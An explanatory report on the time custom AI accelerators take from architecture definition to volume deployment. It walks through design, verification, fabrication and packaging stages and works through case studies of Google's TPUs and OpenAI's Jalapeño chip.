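# How long custom AI accelerators take from design to deployment

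## The stages from architecture definition to deployment

An AI accelerator is a chip for training or running neural networks, the mathematical models behind chatbots, image generators and similar systems. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, so an accelerator devotes much of its area to multiplying units and places fast memory close to them. Nvidia, the largest supplier, sells its accelerators to any buyer. Several of its biggest customers also have their own chips, including Google's TPU, Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA and OpenAI's Jalapeño. A chip that serves one company's own workloads is called a custom accelerator, or custom ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit). Design partners such as Broadcom often supply ready-made circuits and do part of the layout, and a foundry, most often TSMC in Taiwan, usually manufactures the chip.

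Companies and analysts have said that custom AI accelerator projects take anywhere from nine months to four years. The estimates vary partly because some teams work faster than others and some chips are simpler. But people also measure from different starting points to different endpoints, so two accurate figures for the same chip can differ by a factor of two or three.

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to electronic design automation (the software engineers use to design chips), divides the path from the start of design to volume production into thirteen stages. The guide describes this as a simplified view because the stages overlap and loop back. A bug found in testing sends engineers back to the code, and a layout in which a signal arrives too late can send them back even further. This section follows the guide's order but merges some stages.

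### Architecture definition

In the first stage, planners set targets for the chip's performance, power, silicon area, cost and release date. Architects then choose the compute units, the amount and speed of the memory, the links to other chips and the manufacturing process. They draw block diagrams, give each block an area budget and simulate many variants to see which changes improve performance the most. Software can automate much of this search because a simulator can score every variant.

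This stage can be delayed while management approves the project, the engineers finish their previous one, or the foundry prepares a process design kit, the set of files that describes its manufacturing process to the design software. Wong and colleagues explain that real design work typically begins with version 0.5 of a kit, which contains early measurements from silicon, while production designs use version 1.0. Early customers of Intel's 18A process had version 0.3 in September 2022. Version 1.0 came in July 2024, and Intel launched its first 18A processors in January 2026. A team that wants the newest process therefore depends on the foundry's schedule as well as its own. Buyers now also have to tell suppliers, years before they have a chip, what wafers, memory and packaging they will need.

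How long this stage takes depends heavily on how much a team reuses from an earlier chip. The illustrative schedule below allows four months, which is an assumption rather than a measurement.

### RTL and verification

Engineers next describe the chip's logic in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies what every register and data path does in each clock cycle. Wong and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30% of the RTL in a modern system-on-chip is custom logic and the rest is reused or licensed blocks, such as memory controllers and standard interfaces.

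Checking the code takes longer than writing it. In simulation, a test program feeds the design millions of random but legal inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference model. Formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every possible input, or produces a counterexample. Formal tools run out of capacity on wide data paths, which are common in accelerators, so teams use them on selected blocks and simulate the whole chip.

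Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 participants in chip and FPGA projects, found that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects run behind schedule. An FPGA is a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Wong and colleagues put verification as high as 70% of total effort for some designs. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) cites a common estimate that verification accounts for more than half of total spending. These figures suggest that verification is the largest item before manufacture, whether measured by time, effort or money.

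The verification stage ends when tests have exercised enough of the design and no serious bug remains open. Most test cases pass quickly, but the last tenth can take weeks of work by engineers who know where similar designs have failed. The team then declares an RTL freeze, after which it allows only bug fixes, each with a review and fresh checks.

Software teams start work before the RTL is frozen by loading it onto emulators, large arrays of FPGAs that behave like the future chip. Emulators run at about 50 MHz, far slower than finished silicon but around a thousand times faster than simulation in software. That is fast enough to boot an operating system and test drivers months before any chip exists.

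More engineers and servers shorten this stage, since separate teams can test separate blocks at once. The schedule below assumes eight months for RTL and verification together.

### Physical design and tape-out

Physical design turns the RTL code into a chip layout. Synthesis software first converts the RTL into a network of logic gates. Engineers then decide where the large blocks sit, place millions of small cells between them, route the wires and build the network that carries the clock signal. They also add circuits used only to test the finished chip. Each step changes the timing of signals, so engineers rerun the tools many times.

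Engineers run a set of final checks, called signoff, before releasing the design. The layout must match the intended circuit, follow the foundry's geometric rules, deliver steady voltage across the chip, and meet its timing requirements at every expected temperature and voltage. The foundry's rules for an advanced process can fill more than 1,000 pages.

A complete pass through the design software takes months even for large teams, according to *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting design quality from code. Parts of it have become much faster. Google used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, to arrange the blocks of its TPUs, and the system produced manufacturable floorplans in hours instead of months, according to *GenAI for Systems* (2026). But floorplanning is only one step, and a late change to the RTL can undo the work of every step. Krishna and colleagues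 describe such a last-minute change as the most expensive and painful part of the process.

Tape-out is when the team sends the finished layout file to the foundry. The name dates from when teams sent the file on magnetic tape. Companies often announce tape-out in press releases because it has an exact date, but the foundry has not yet made the chip at that point.

### Masks, wafers and packages

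The foundry first turns the layout into a mask set, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the design onto silicon wafers. Software deliberately distorts the patterns to cancel optical errors, and then mask-writing machines draw them. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) estimates that a mask set for a 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million, which is why teams check the design so extensively before committing to manufacture.

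Figures for mask-making time are old. Semiconductor Digest's *eBeam Initiative surveys report increased optimism for EUV and new photomask trends* (2017) summarised a 2016–17 survey of mask makers, in which masks for the more critical layers at 7 to 10 nanometres took nearly 12 days on average. Newer processes rely more on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer patterns. In a later industry survey covered by Semiconductor Digest (2022), 70% of respondents expected EUV masks to still take longer than optical masks in 2024. A mask specialist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* reported far more concern among customers about delivery speed. For a current leading-edge chip, 12 days per critical mask is therefore better treated as a minimum, and a month for the full set is a reasonable guess.

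Wafer fabrication comes next. The standard reference is a submission to the US government by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), the trade body of American chipmakers. It gives an average fabrication time of about 12 weeks, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, and a range of 400 to 1,400 steps. These figures are from 2021, when the leading process in production was 5 nanometres.

More recent figures are similar. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (Van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical turnaround of 120 days, or about 17 weeks, for 2-nanometre wafers. That figure comes from Rapidus, a Japanese foundry that markets itself on speed and so has a reason to overstate the typical time. But Wong and colleagues independently give three to four months for fabrication. The same guide also gives 8 to 12 weeks for the whole interval from tape-out to first silicon, which is hard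 to reconcile with its longer figure and is closer to the 2021 average for all chips. For an accelerator on a leading process, four months is the safer planning estimate.

Extra engineers can do little to shorten those four months, because a wafer has to go through its steps in order. A customer can save several weeks on the first wafers by paying for a hot lot, a batch that the foundry moves ahead of others. Rapidus, which plans mass production for 2027, uses machines that process wafers one at a time instead of in batches, and aims for 50 days for normal production and 15 for hot lots. A customer without a reservation may also have to wait before the first step begins. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reported that TSMC could not meet demand for 3-nanometre wafers even after expanding capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 a month.

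Finished wafers still need packaging. A lithography machine can print a die of at most 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure, so large accelerators join several dies in one package. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the compute dies and supply them with data. One way to connect these parts is TSMC's CoWoS process, which mounts them on a shared layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Assembly can begin only when every part has arrived, so a shortage of either memory or compute dies stops it.

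None of the general figures for this step is specific to HBM packages. In an article republished by EMSNow, the Semiconductor Industry Association said assembly, testing and packaging can add six weeks, for a total of up to 26 weeks from order to delivery. ECIA, a trade body for the electronic components industry, gives four to eight weeks for the step. Both figures cover ordinary chips with one die in a simple package. A large accelerator has more parts and more joints that can fail, so the upper end of those ranges is a more plausible starting estimate for volume production.

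### Bring-up and qualification

When the first packaged chips reach the laboratory, engineers power them up and test whether the design works. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026), an account of a teaching programme that follows industrial practice, lists the checks in order: power, clock and reset first, then the debug port that gives access to the chip's internals, and then each subsystem, tested by running software on it. For an accelerator, the later steps include running real neural networks and connecting many chips.

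This stage can go very fast if the software is ready. In its announcement of the Maia 200 inference accelerator, Microsoft says that AI models ran on the chip within days after the first packaged part arrived. It credits a development environment in which teams had tuned the silicon, the network and the software together long before then. However, running a model is an early milestone of bring-up, and finding the rarer faults takes longer.

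Engineers call each version of the silicon a stepping and label the first one A0. A small fix that alters only the wiring layers might produce A1, and a full revision with a new mask set produces B0. Wong and colleagues write that A0 rarely goes into production. Siemens EDA's announcement of its survey results, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), supports this, with 5% of respondents on chip projects reporting success with first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. The respondents were reporting on their own projects to a company that sells verification tools, and the chip side of the survey had only 320 participants. Even so, a schedule with no time for a respin depends on first-silicon success, which few teams now achieve. Each respin requires new masks and another pass through the fab, which adds months.

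Finished chips go through three kinds of testing, and a chip can pass any one and fail the others. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes bring-up, which establishes whether the design works; production testing, which screens each manufactured unit for defects; and qualification, which shows whether the product will stay reliable under heat, stress and long operation.

To qualify chips, engineers run them at temperatures above their normal operating range to provoke early failures. Wong and colleagues give an average of 72 to 168 hours for this test, and up to 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, for aerospace and automotive parts. Other tests expose packages to humidity and repeated heating and cooling. The test hours are a small part of the total time. A team also needs enough chips to test, time to investigate any that fail, and system-level trials in which chips run real software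 on the boards they will be used on.

### Ramp and installation

The ramp is the rise from the first production units to full volume. Its pace depends on yield, the share of working chips on each wafer, and on how many wafers and packages the company has reserved. Engineers can see whether an adjustment has raised the yield only after more wafers have come through the fab. The Semiconductor Industry Association said it takes about 24 weeks to perfect a chip's fabrication and raise yield and volume. Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, an analyst note, measures from tape-out, which is earlier, and says that reaching commercial yield used to take three to six months on mature processes and now takes about a year on advanced ones.

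Installation in data centres is the last stage and the one with the least public information. Accelerators go into racks with processors, network switches, power supplies and, increasingly, liquid cooling, and any of these can arrive late. The building also needs enough electricity. A company can prepare most of this in advance. Microsoft tested its network and cooling unit early for Maia 200, and says it cut the time from first silicon to the first rack in a data centre to less than half that of comparable programmes. Microsoft's comparison does not give the time in months.

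### An illustrative schedule

The table below combines the stages for a hypothetical custom accelerator on a leading process. The fabrication time follows the published figures above, and the packaging time is the low end of the general range because the first lots are small. The times for design, bring-up and installation are assumptions. The largest simplification is the assumption that the first silicon needs no respin.

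| Stage | Months | Month at end | What mainly sets the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and planning | 2 | 2 | People and approvals |
| Architecture definition | 4 | 6 | Engineers, tools, the foundry's design kit |
| RTL and verification | 8 | 14 | Engineers, tools, servers |
| Physical design and signoff | 4 | 18: **tape-out** | Engineers, tools |
| Mask making | 1 | 19 | Physical processing |
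| Wafer fabrication | 4 | 23 | Physical processing, queues |
| Packaging with HBM | 1 | 24: **first samples** | Physical processing, parts supply |
| Bring-up | 2 | 26 | Engineers, readiness of software |
| Production wafers and packaging, with qualification alongside | 5 | 31 | Physical processing, queues |
| Installation of the first racks | 1 | 32: **first deployment** | Equipment, power, cooling |
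| Rest of the ramp | 4 | 36: **full volume** | Yield, reserved capacity |

The company takes a risk by starting its production wafers at month 26, as bring-up ends, and qualifying the chip while those wafers are in the fab. If the chip fails qualification, the company may have to scrap them. Waiting for the result would avoid that risk, but if qualification takes three months, the first production parts would arrive at month 34 instead of 31.

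If better tools halved the time in this schedule from the start of architecture to tape-out, from 16 months to 8, anyone who measured only design-to-tape-out time would report a chip in half the time. The whole project would shrink by only 22%, from 36 months to 28, because the 18 months after tape-out would stay the same. Masks, wafers and packages take up 11 of those 18 months.

Wang makes the same point with a slightly different model. In his middle scenario, specification and coding go four times as fast and verification twice as fast, while manufacturing speeds up by only 3%. The time to a qualified chip falls by 32%. Wang chose these inputs for illustration rather than measuring them, so the 32% is not a forecast. Whatever the exact inputs, manufacturing takes up a growing share of the remaining time as design gets quicker. Better verification can also prevent a respin, a benefit neither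 calculation includes. Each respin avoided saves another round of masks, wafers, packaging and bring-up, which takes eight months on this schedule, not including the redesign.

### Where the clock starts and stops

A company can start its clock when it hires the first engineers, when architecture work begins, or when the first RTL appears. It can stop it at tape-out, at the first samples, at the first deployment or at full volume. For the imaginary chip above, these choices give twelve different answers, in months:

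| Clock starts at | Tape-out | First samples | First deployment | Full volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hires (month 0) | 18 | 24 | 32 | 36 |
| Architecture definition (month 2) | 16 | 22 | 30 | 34 |
| First RTL (month 6) | 12 | 18 | 26 | 30 |

Depending on the start and end points used, the shortest figure for development time is a third of the longest, and all of the figures are accurate. The start point is harder for outsiders to establish than the end point. Tape-out and first deployment are specific events, but "the start of design" can mean the first sketch or the first line of code, and a company that wants to look fast has an incentive to choose the later one.

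Published estimates for the industry are consistent with this picture. Krishna and colleagues write that bringing a leading-edge design to market takes 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million, even with hundreds of engineers. They present this as common knowledge, without data. Ishimaru's conference abstract on Rapidus's approach gives about three years from concept design to product shipment for dedicated chips. Both estimates call for some caution because their sources have reason to portray current development as slow. Krishna and colleagues are building an AI agent that designs chips, and Rapidus offers quick fabrication. Still, their upper figures match the 32 to 36 months in the first row of the table.

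The lower figure of 18 months is harder to reach. The imaginary chip needs fourteen months from tape-out to first deployment, leaving four for the entire design. A team that reuses most of an earlier chip might manage it. Otherwise, 18 months looks more like the time from first RTL to first samples, or from first hires to tape-out, than the time to market. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* makes clear that OpenAI's nine months for Jalapeño, the most quoted recent figure, run from initial design to tape-out, so the comparable figure in the table is sixteen months, not thirty-six.

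## Google's first TPU and the problem of designing for future models

Google beat even the 18-month estimate with its first Tensor Processing Unit, TPU v1, which was running in its data centres 15 months after the project began. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, explain why the company was in a hurry. Google had considered special chips since 2006, but it had enough spare computing capacity to run the few suitable applications almost for free. In 2013, however, it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition on ordinary processors would require it to double its data centres. Google therefore started an urgent project to build a chip for inference, which means running models that have already been trained, and bought GPUs for training. The goal was ten times the cost-performance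 of a GPU.

### What the 15 months covered

*In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), a set of slides for a chip conference, lists the work done in Google's 15 months: inventing the architecture and compiler, then designing, building, testing and deploying the hardware. The 15 months therefore run from architecture definition to first deployment. The hypothetical chip in the previous section needs 30 months for the same interval.

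The calendar dates are less exact. The slides put the start of the project in 2014. Jouppi (2025), the chip's senior architect, writes in his retrospective *Architectures for the AI Era* that it started in late 2013 and that the chip was in fabrication by late 2014. By his dates, the team took about a year or slightly less to reach fabrication, and the chip entered service a few months later, in early 2015. The imaginary chip takes 16 months before tape-out and 14 after it, so Google seems to have saved more time after tape-out than before. A few months leaves almost no time for a respin, so Google probably deployed its first silicon or something very close to it.

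The 15 months do not cover all of the work. The team began with FPGAs but abandoned them because they could not compete with GPUs, and it is unclear whether the 15 months include that phase. Software work continued long after the chip entered service. Developing an improved memory allocator, for example, took the first 18 months of deployment. It cut the on-chip memory needed by the largest application from 24 to 14 mebibytes. Google has also not published how many chips it had installed at month 15, so the figure does not measure how quickly it scaled up deployment.

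### How the team saved time

The team put the chip on a card that fits a server's disk slot and connects over PCIe, the standard link for add-in devices. Jouppi and colleagues write that they did this to reduce the chance of delay, since Google could plug the cards into its existing servers.

Current data-centre chips cannot be deployed as quickly as the first TPU. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil et al., 2020) calculates that a single TPU v2 would have needed 60 to 400 days to train Google's production models, so Google built v2 as a supercomputer of 256 chips with its own network. *Our eighth generation TPUs* (Vahdat) describes the training chip TPU 8t, which comes in groups of 9,600 with liquid cooling and Google's own host processors. Installation can delay systems of this kind by months. Google could not use a TPU v3 system until technicians had installed and tested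 all 1,024 chips and every cable, so one late component delayed the whole system. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian et al., 2023) reports that optical switches removed this problem in the next generation, because each rack of 64 chips could enter service as soon as it was ready.

Restricting the chip to inference also saved time, because training needs more memory, wider number formats and fast links between chips. TPU v1 could use 8-bit integers, whose multipliers take about a sixth of the area and energy of 16-bit floating-point ones. Companies can still build chips mainly for inference, such as Google's TPU 8i. Doing so saves less time now because the largest models no longer fit on one chip, so inference chips need fast links too.

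TPU v1's main computing unit is a 256 by 256 grid of identical multiplying cells, called a systolic array. The chip loads a model's weights into the grid from the top and feeds data in from the left. Each cell multiplies its weight by the passing data and adds the product to a running sum, which takes very little control logic. The chip has only about a dozen instructions, and the host server sends them, so the designers did not have to build circuits to fetch them. Control took up 2% of the chip's area. A modern team can reuse the grid, but Google gave up the host-driven instructions in TPU v2. Its cores fetch their own instructions because researchers who train models keep changing what they want the chip to do.

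The team used DDR3, the ordinary server memory of the time, which avoided both HBM and the advanced packaging that HBM requires. But DDR3 made the chip much slower. The chip could read its weights at 34 gigabytes a second, against 160 for Nvidia's K80, a GPU in the same data centres, and four of the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues studied spent much of their time waiting for memory. The team later modelled a version it might have built if it had had more than 15 months. Replacing DDR3 with the K80's type of memory would have made the chip about 3.2 times as fast on Google's actual mix of work, while a 50% faster clock would have added almost nothing.

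The deadline therefore left TPU v1 with about a third of the speed it might have had. Google could accept this because the chip was still about 15 times as fast as a K80 on the same work. A company competing with current Nvidia GPUs has no such margin. TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of HBM, and few would want to run large models on it if that memory had been left out to save a few months.

Finally, Google chose a 28-nanometre manufacturing process, as Nvidia did for the K80, when Intel was already making server processors at 22 nanometres. Jouppi and colleagues do not say that this saved time, but it very likely did, because a mature process has a finished design kit and needs fewer manufacturing steps. A company could still choose an older process today, but its chips would do less work per watt, and Vahdat calls electricity a binding constraint on data centres.

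The team also left out circuits that skip multiplications by zero, along with many energy-saving features. At 10% load, TPU v1 drew 88% of its full-load power, compared with 56% for the Intel processor. These omissions suggest that 15 months was a minimum for a deliberately limited chip and is a poor guide to how long a full-featured one should take.

### Predicting machine learning two to five years ahead

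A fast schedule also reduces the risk that the chip is out of date when it arrives. Dean (2019) describes this problem from Google's experience in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*. A chip project often takes 18 to 24 months from the start of design to installation in a data centre, and the chip must then serve for at least three years to repay its cost. Designers therefore have to predict what machine learning will look like from about two to five years after they start.

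Google has used TPU v4, for example, since 2020. It has not published the project's start date, but if the chip entered service in mid-2020, then by Dean's figures the project would have started in the second half of 2018, and three years of service would run to mid-2023. The designers would have had to decide in 2018 what the chip should do well in 2023.

Google's workload changed greatly over those years. The table shows the share of TPU use by type of network, using data from Jouppi and colleagues' paper on TPU v4. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time. Transformers, which process many parts of a sequence at once, are the basis of today's large language models.

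| Date | Work measured | Simple layered and recommendation networks | Recurrent | Convolutional (mostly images) | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Inference | 61% | 29% | 5% | None listed |
| April 2019 | Training and inference | 27% | 21% | 24% | 21% |
| February 2020 | Inference | 25% | 29% | 18% | 28% |
| October 2022 | Training | 24% | 2% | 12% | 57% |

The rows cover different chips and different kinds of work, so the rise from nothing to 57% overstates the change. The two inference rows are a fairer comparison, and there Transformers went from nothing to 28% of the measured work in under four years. All of that 28% was BERT, a family of language models that Google researchers published in October 2018. BERT reached that share 16 months after publication, which is less time than Dean allows for a chip to reach the data centre.

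Designing chips faster only partly solves the problem of predicting future models. At TPU v1's pace of 15 months, designers would have to predict from 1.25 to 4.25 years ahead, instead of two to five, because the chips would still be in service for three years. A company could replace its chips sooner, but each would then have less time to earn back its cost.

The forecast can be rough, though, because designers can leave room for change and programmers can adapt software to the chip after it ships. Norrie and colleagues report that between two rounds of an industry benchmark, in November 2018 and May 2019, one of Google's production models became 1.8 times as fast and another 1.6 times, through better use of number formats and placement of data. Dean's remedy is to bring chip architects, software engineers and machine-learning researchers together early, so that the architects hear about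 research trends before they fix the design. This probably works best for a company like Google, which employs all three groups and runs much of the work itself.

### A bet that held and one that did not

TPU v1's designers bet that future networks would still spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Transformers did not exist yet, but they also spend most of their time on matrix multiplication. Jouppi's retrospective describes the systolic array, the grid of cells that multiplies matrices, as the first key insight behind the TPU, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still called it the heart of the chip in November 2026. Only the array's size needed correcting, because a small matrix leaves much of a large grid idle. TPU v2 therefore used several grids of 128 by 128 cells, which Norrie and colleagues found kept about 1.6 times as much of the hardware busy for the same total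 computing power.

TPU v1 had no floating-point arithmetic, so developers had to convert their models to 8-bit integers, a step known as quantization. This suited the applications of the time, and the chip covered about 95% of Google's inference demand. But *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Patterson, 2021) includes the need for floating point in some inference tasks among the lessons that changed Google's views, and gives two reasons. Some applications, such as segmentation, which divides an image into its parts, work badly after quantization. Developers had also told the TPU v1 team that they could accept a 1% loss of accuracy, but as models improved, 1% became a large loss.

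Google also misjudged nearer-term needs. In 2014 some of its developers expected that applications would tolerate delays while requests accumulated into large batches, which keep the chip busy, but most applications turned out to need quick responses. The developers of one application set a limit of 10 milliseconds in 2014 and cut it to 7 when they moved to the TPU. The chip could meet such limits because its simple design made its timing very predictable. A larger surprise came in late 2014, when TPU v1 was still being fabricated. Google's engineers realised that a shortage of computing power for training was holding back new models. TPU v1 could not train models, so they decided to build TPU v2.

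### Later TPUs and what their release dates show

TPU v2 entered service in 2017, two to three years after that decision, even though Jouppi recalls a plan to invent no more than necessary. It had HBM, floating-point arithmetic and links between chips, which were most of the features TPU v1 lacked. Those two to three years are at or above the top of Dean's range and are probably a better guide than 15 months to how long a new training chip takes.

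The table shows when each generation appeared. The years for TPU v2 and for v4 through Ironwood come from Google's history of the product line.

| Generation | Release |
|---|---|
| TPU v1 | 2015, inside Google only |
| TPU v2 | 2017 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 |
| TPU v4 | 2021, after use inside Google from 2020 |
| TPU v5e and v5p | 2023 |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 2024 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 |
| TPU 8t and 8i | Announced April 2026 |
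| TPU 8tx and 8i Max | Announced November 2026 |

Google has been introducing new TPU generations more quickly. The first eight came over 11 years, about 19 months apart on average, but since 2023 there has been a new one every year. The pace also depends on whether one counts announcements or availability. When Vahdat announced TPU 8t and 8i in April 2026, he expected customers to have them later that year. After the November announcement, Google Cloud still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon", so the 2026 entries are not yet comparable with the earlier ones.

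*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) counts four new TPU systems in a single year, but not all were designed from scratch. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) reports that 8tx uses the same architecture as 8t, with AMD host processors and added protection for confidential data. TPU 8i Max doubles the computing power and memory of 8i. It does this by putting two chips in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*.

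TPU v3 is an earlier example of such reuse. Most of the team was busy with the bring-up of TPU v2, so the engineers could make only limited changes to the logic. They added a second matrix unit to each core, raised the clock speed by 30% and doubled the memory capacity. TPU v3 followed about a year after v2, which was possible only because the team had already done most of the work while developing v2.

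Release dates cannot show design time because projects overlap. A company that releases a chip every 12 months and spends 30 months on each has two or three projects under way at once. If each project took 48 months, the company would have four under way, but its release dates would be the same. Vahdat writes that Google foresaw the demand for inference that led to its eighth-generation TPU "several years ago". That is consistent with a project much longer than the one-year gap since Ironwood, but it does not establish the project's length.

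## OpenAI's Jalapeño and what its nine months measured

Most of the dates that Google leaves out are public for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom for large language model inference. In its announcement of 24 June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the two companies had gone from initial design to manufacturing tape-out in nine months. It believes that no other advanced, high-performance custom chip has had a faster development cycle.

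OpenAI describes the nine months in a summary line on the same page as the time from "design to production", which is a different claim. This may only be loose wording, since manufacturing begins after tape-out, but two months later OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production. Someone who read only the summary line could conclude that OpenAI was mass-producing the chip nine months after starting work on it.

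### From the first hires to volume production

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, sent analysts to OpenAI's laboratory to see the chip tested. Their account, *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), covers a longer period than OpenAI's nine months. It dates the start of design work to mid-2024 and the tape-out to November 2025, and counts about 16 months from the first hires to tape-out. If OpenAI's nine months end at the same tape-out, they began in about February 2025, about seven months after the first hires.

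OpenAI has not explained what it counts as initial design. Hiring must have filled part of those seven months, but the analysts say design work was under way from mid-2024. The team may therefore have settled some of the architecture before the nine months began.

By late August 2026 the team had spent three months on bring-up with real silicon, so the first chips must have reached the laboratory around late May, six months after tape-out. The illustrative schedule also allows six months for masks, wafers and packaging.

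The table below is in calendar months and is based on an assumed date of July 2024 for the first hires. The two implied dates come from the arithmetic above, and the last two rows show plans.

| Milestone | Date | Months from first hires | Months from initial design | Months from tape-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hires | Mid-2024 | 0 | | |
| Initial design (implied) | February 2025 | 7 | 0 | |
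| Tape-out | November 2025 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| First silicon (implied) | Late May 2026 | 22 | 15 | 6 |
| First published test results | August 2026 | 25 | 18 | 9 |
| First deployment (planned) | December 2026 | 29 | 22 | 13 |
| Most of the output (planned) | End of 2027 | 41 | 34 | 25 |

The figures of nine, 16 and 41 months (roughly three and a half years) can therefore all be true of the same chip. OpenAI's nine-month figure covers less than a quarter of the time from the first hires to volume production.

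A second nine-month interval could be confused with the first. Shan and colleagues write that the test results came from A0 silicon "just 9 months into the program", but by their dates those nine months run from tape-out to August 2026, when the project was about 25 months old.

Measured from the first hires, Jalapeño does not look exceptionally fast. It took 16 months to reach tape-out, with first deployment planned at 29 months and volume at 41. The hypothetical chip in the illustrative schedule reaches the same milestones at 18, 32 and 36 months, though it needs no respin. Jalapeño's schedule is still impressive for a company that had never designed a chip, but it was far ahead of an ordinary schedule only in the stretch OpenAI chose to publicise.

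SemiAnalysis specifies that November 2025 was the tape-out of the CoWoS design, meaning the whole package rather than the compute die alone. OpenAI may have sent the die's layout to the foundry earlier. If so, the wafers had more than six months to go through the fab, and measuring up to the die's tape-out would give yet another figure.

### The B0 stepping and the slow ramp

Volume is due 25 months after tape-out, seven months more than in the illustrative schedule. One probable reason is a second version of the silicon, the B0 stepping, which was in the fab by late August, about three months after the first A0 chips arrived. B0 delivers roughly 25% more performance per watt and much better tracing, which records what happens inside the chip as it runs. The analysts think experience with A0 probably shaped the tracing. OpenAI has not disclosed whether B0 also fixes faults.

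These wafers would have come out of the fab between September and December, after about four months, and would still have needed packaging and testing. Any chips that OpenAI installs in 2026 could be A0 parts or the earliest B0 parts. The volume planned for 2027 is presumably B0, since few companies would build the weaker version in quantity once the better one worked.

Supply is another likely cause. Jalapeño uses HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, which only Nvidia and AMD had adopted before. In *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, Peddie considers hardware supply and data-centre operations the real constraints now, rather than the chip's design.

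### Whether deployment began in 2026

OpenAI's deployment target slipped before tape-out. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that the project had run into problems with Broadcom and that an internal target of the second quarter of 2026 had moved to the third quarter at the earliest. The first silicon arrived in late May, near the end of the second quarter, so the original target must have depended on an earlier tape-out. The nine-month design was apparently late by OpenAI's own schedule, even though it was fast for the industry.

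As of June 2026, OpenAI planned to have the chips handling customers' queries by the end of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), published in August, gave the same deadline but more cautiously stated that deployment would begin within OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Reports such as Business Today's *OpenAI reveals how Jalapeño Chip performs, wider deployment coming in 2027* (2026) put wider deployment in 2027.

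As of 5 December 2026, there was no public report that deployment had begun, and OpenAI was still looking for space for large numbers of the chips. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* described negotiations over about 300 megawatts of them in a data centre that OpenAI would lease from SB Energy, which is majority-owned by SoftBank. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*, adds that the data centre would be near Austin, Texas, and would be the first site to house the chips on a large scale, but that its two buildings are still being planned. Reuters could not verify the report.

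OpenAI could still meet its date despite these talks, because "begin" sets no minimum and a few racks in an existing building would satisfy it. Large-scale deployment is a long way off, though. In August OpenAI had only engineering samples, and Peddie gives the near-term goal as 100 megawatts, which is enough for at most about 140,000 chips at 700 watts each, ignoring everything else in the building that draws power.

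### Why the design went quickly

Google's first TPU team saved time by using an old manufacturing process and ordinary memory, but OpenAI used newer technology for both in Jalapeño. TSMC makes the chip's compute die on N3P, a 3-nanometre process, and the die is about as large as a lithography machine can print. The package also holds HBM4 memory and a separate die for the links to other chips. In the August tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. OpenAI supplied those figures, although SemiAnalysis checked runs in person.

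Some factors reduced the design work. The chip does only inference, and a first chip has no older software to support. Its matrix unit is a systolic array similar to the TPU's. The designers also divided the cores and memory into slices, each with quick access to its own part of the HBM, so they didn't need a memory system as complicated as a GPU's. But these savings were modest, and the designers added work by using out-of-order cores, which can start later instructions while earlier ones wait for data. Most accelerators use simpler cores.

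Broadcom's experience probably explains more. OpenAI did the core design. Broadcom supplied networking technology and handled the silicon implementation, which turns a logical design into a chip that a foundry can make. Futurum argues that the nine months depended on a decade of Broadcom's packaging work and years of earlier custom-chip programmes.

OpenAI calls Jalapeño a blank-slate design. That can be true of the architecture even if Broadcom reused much of the rest, because custom logic is usually a minority of the code in a modern chip. Design partners tend to have circuits such as memory controllers and high-speed links ready. The companies have not disclosed which blocks Broadcom reused, so outsiders cannot work out how many months the reuse saved. Futurum's explanation is the most plausible one available, but it is based on Broadcom's history rather than on any record of this project.

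Money must have helped too, because extra engineers and servers shorten verification. Shan and colleagues credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team, but don't say how much was spent. Spending alone is clearly not enough, since they contrast Jalapeño with Meta's and Microsoft's chip programmes, which they think have not succeeded despite much longer efforts.

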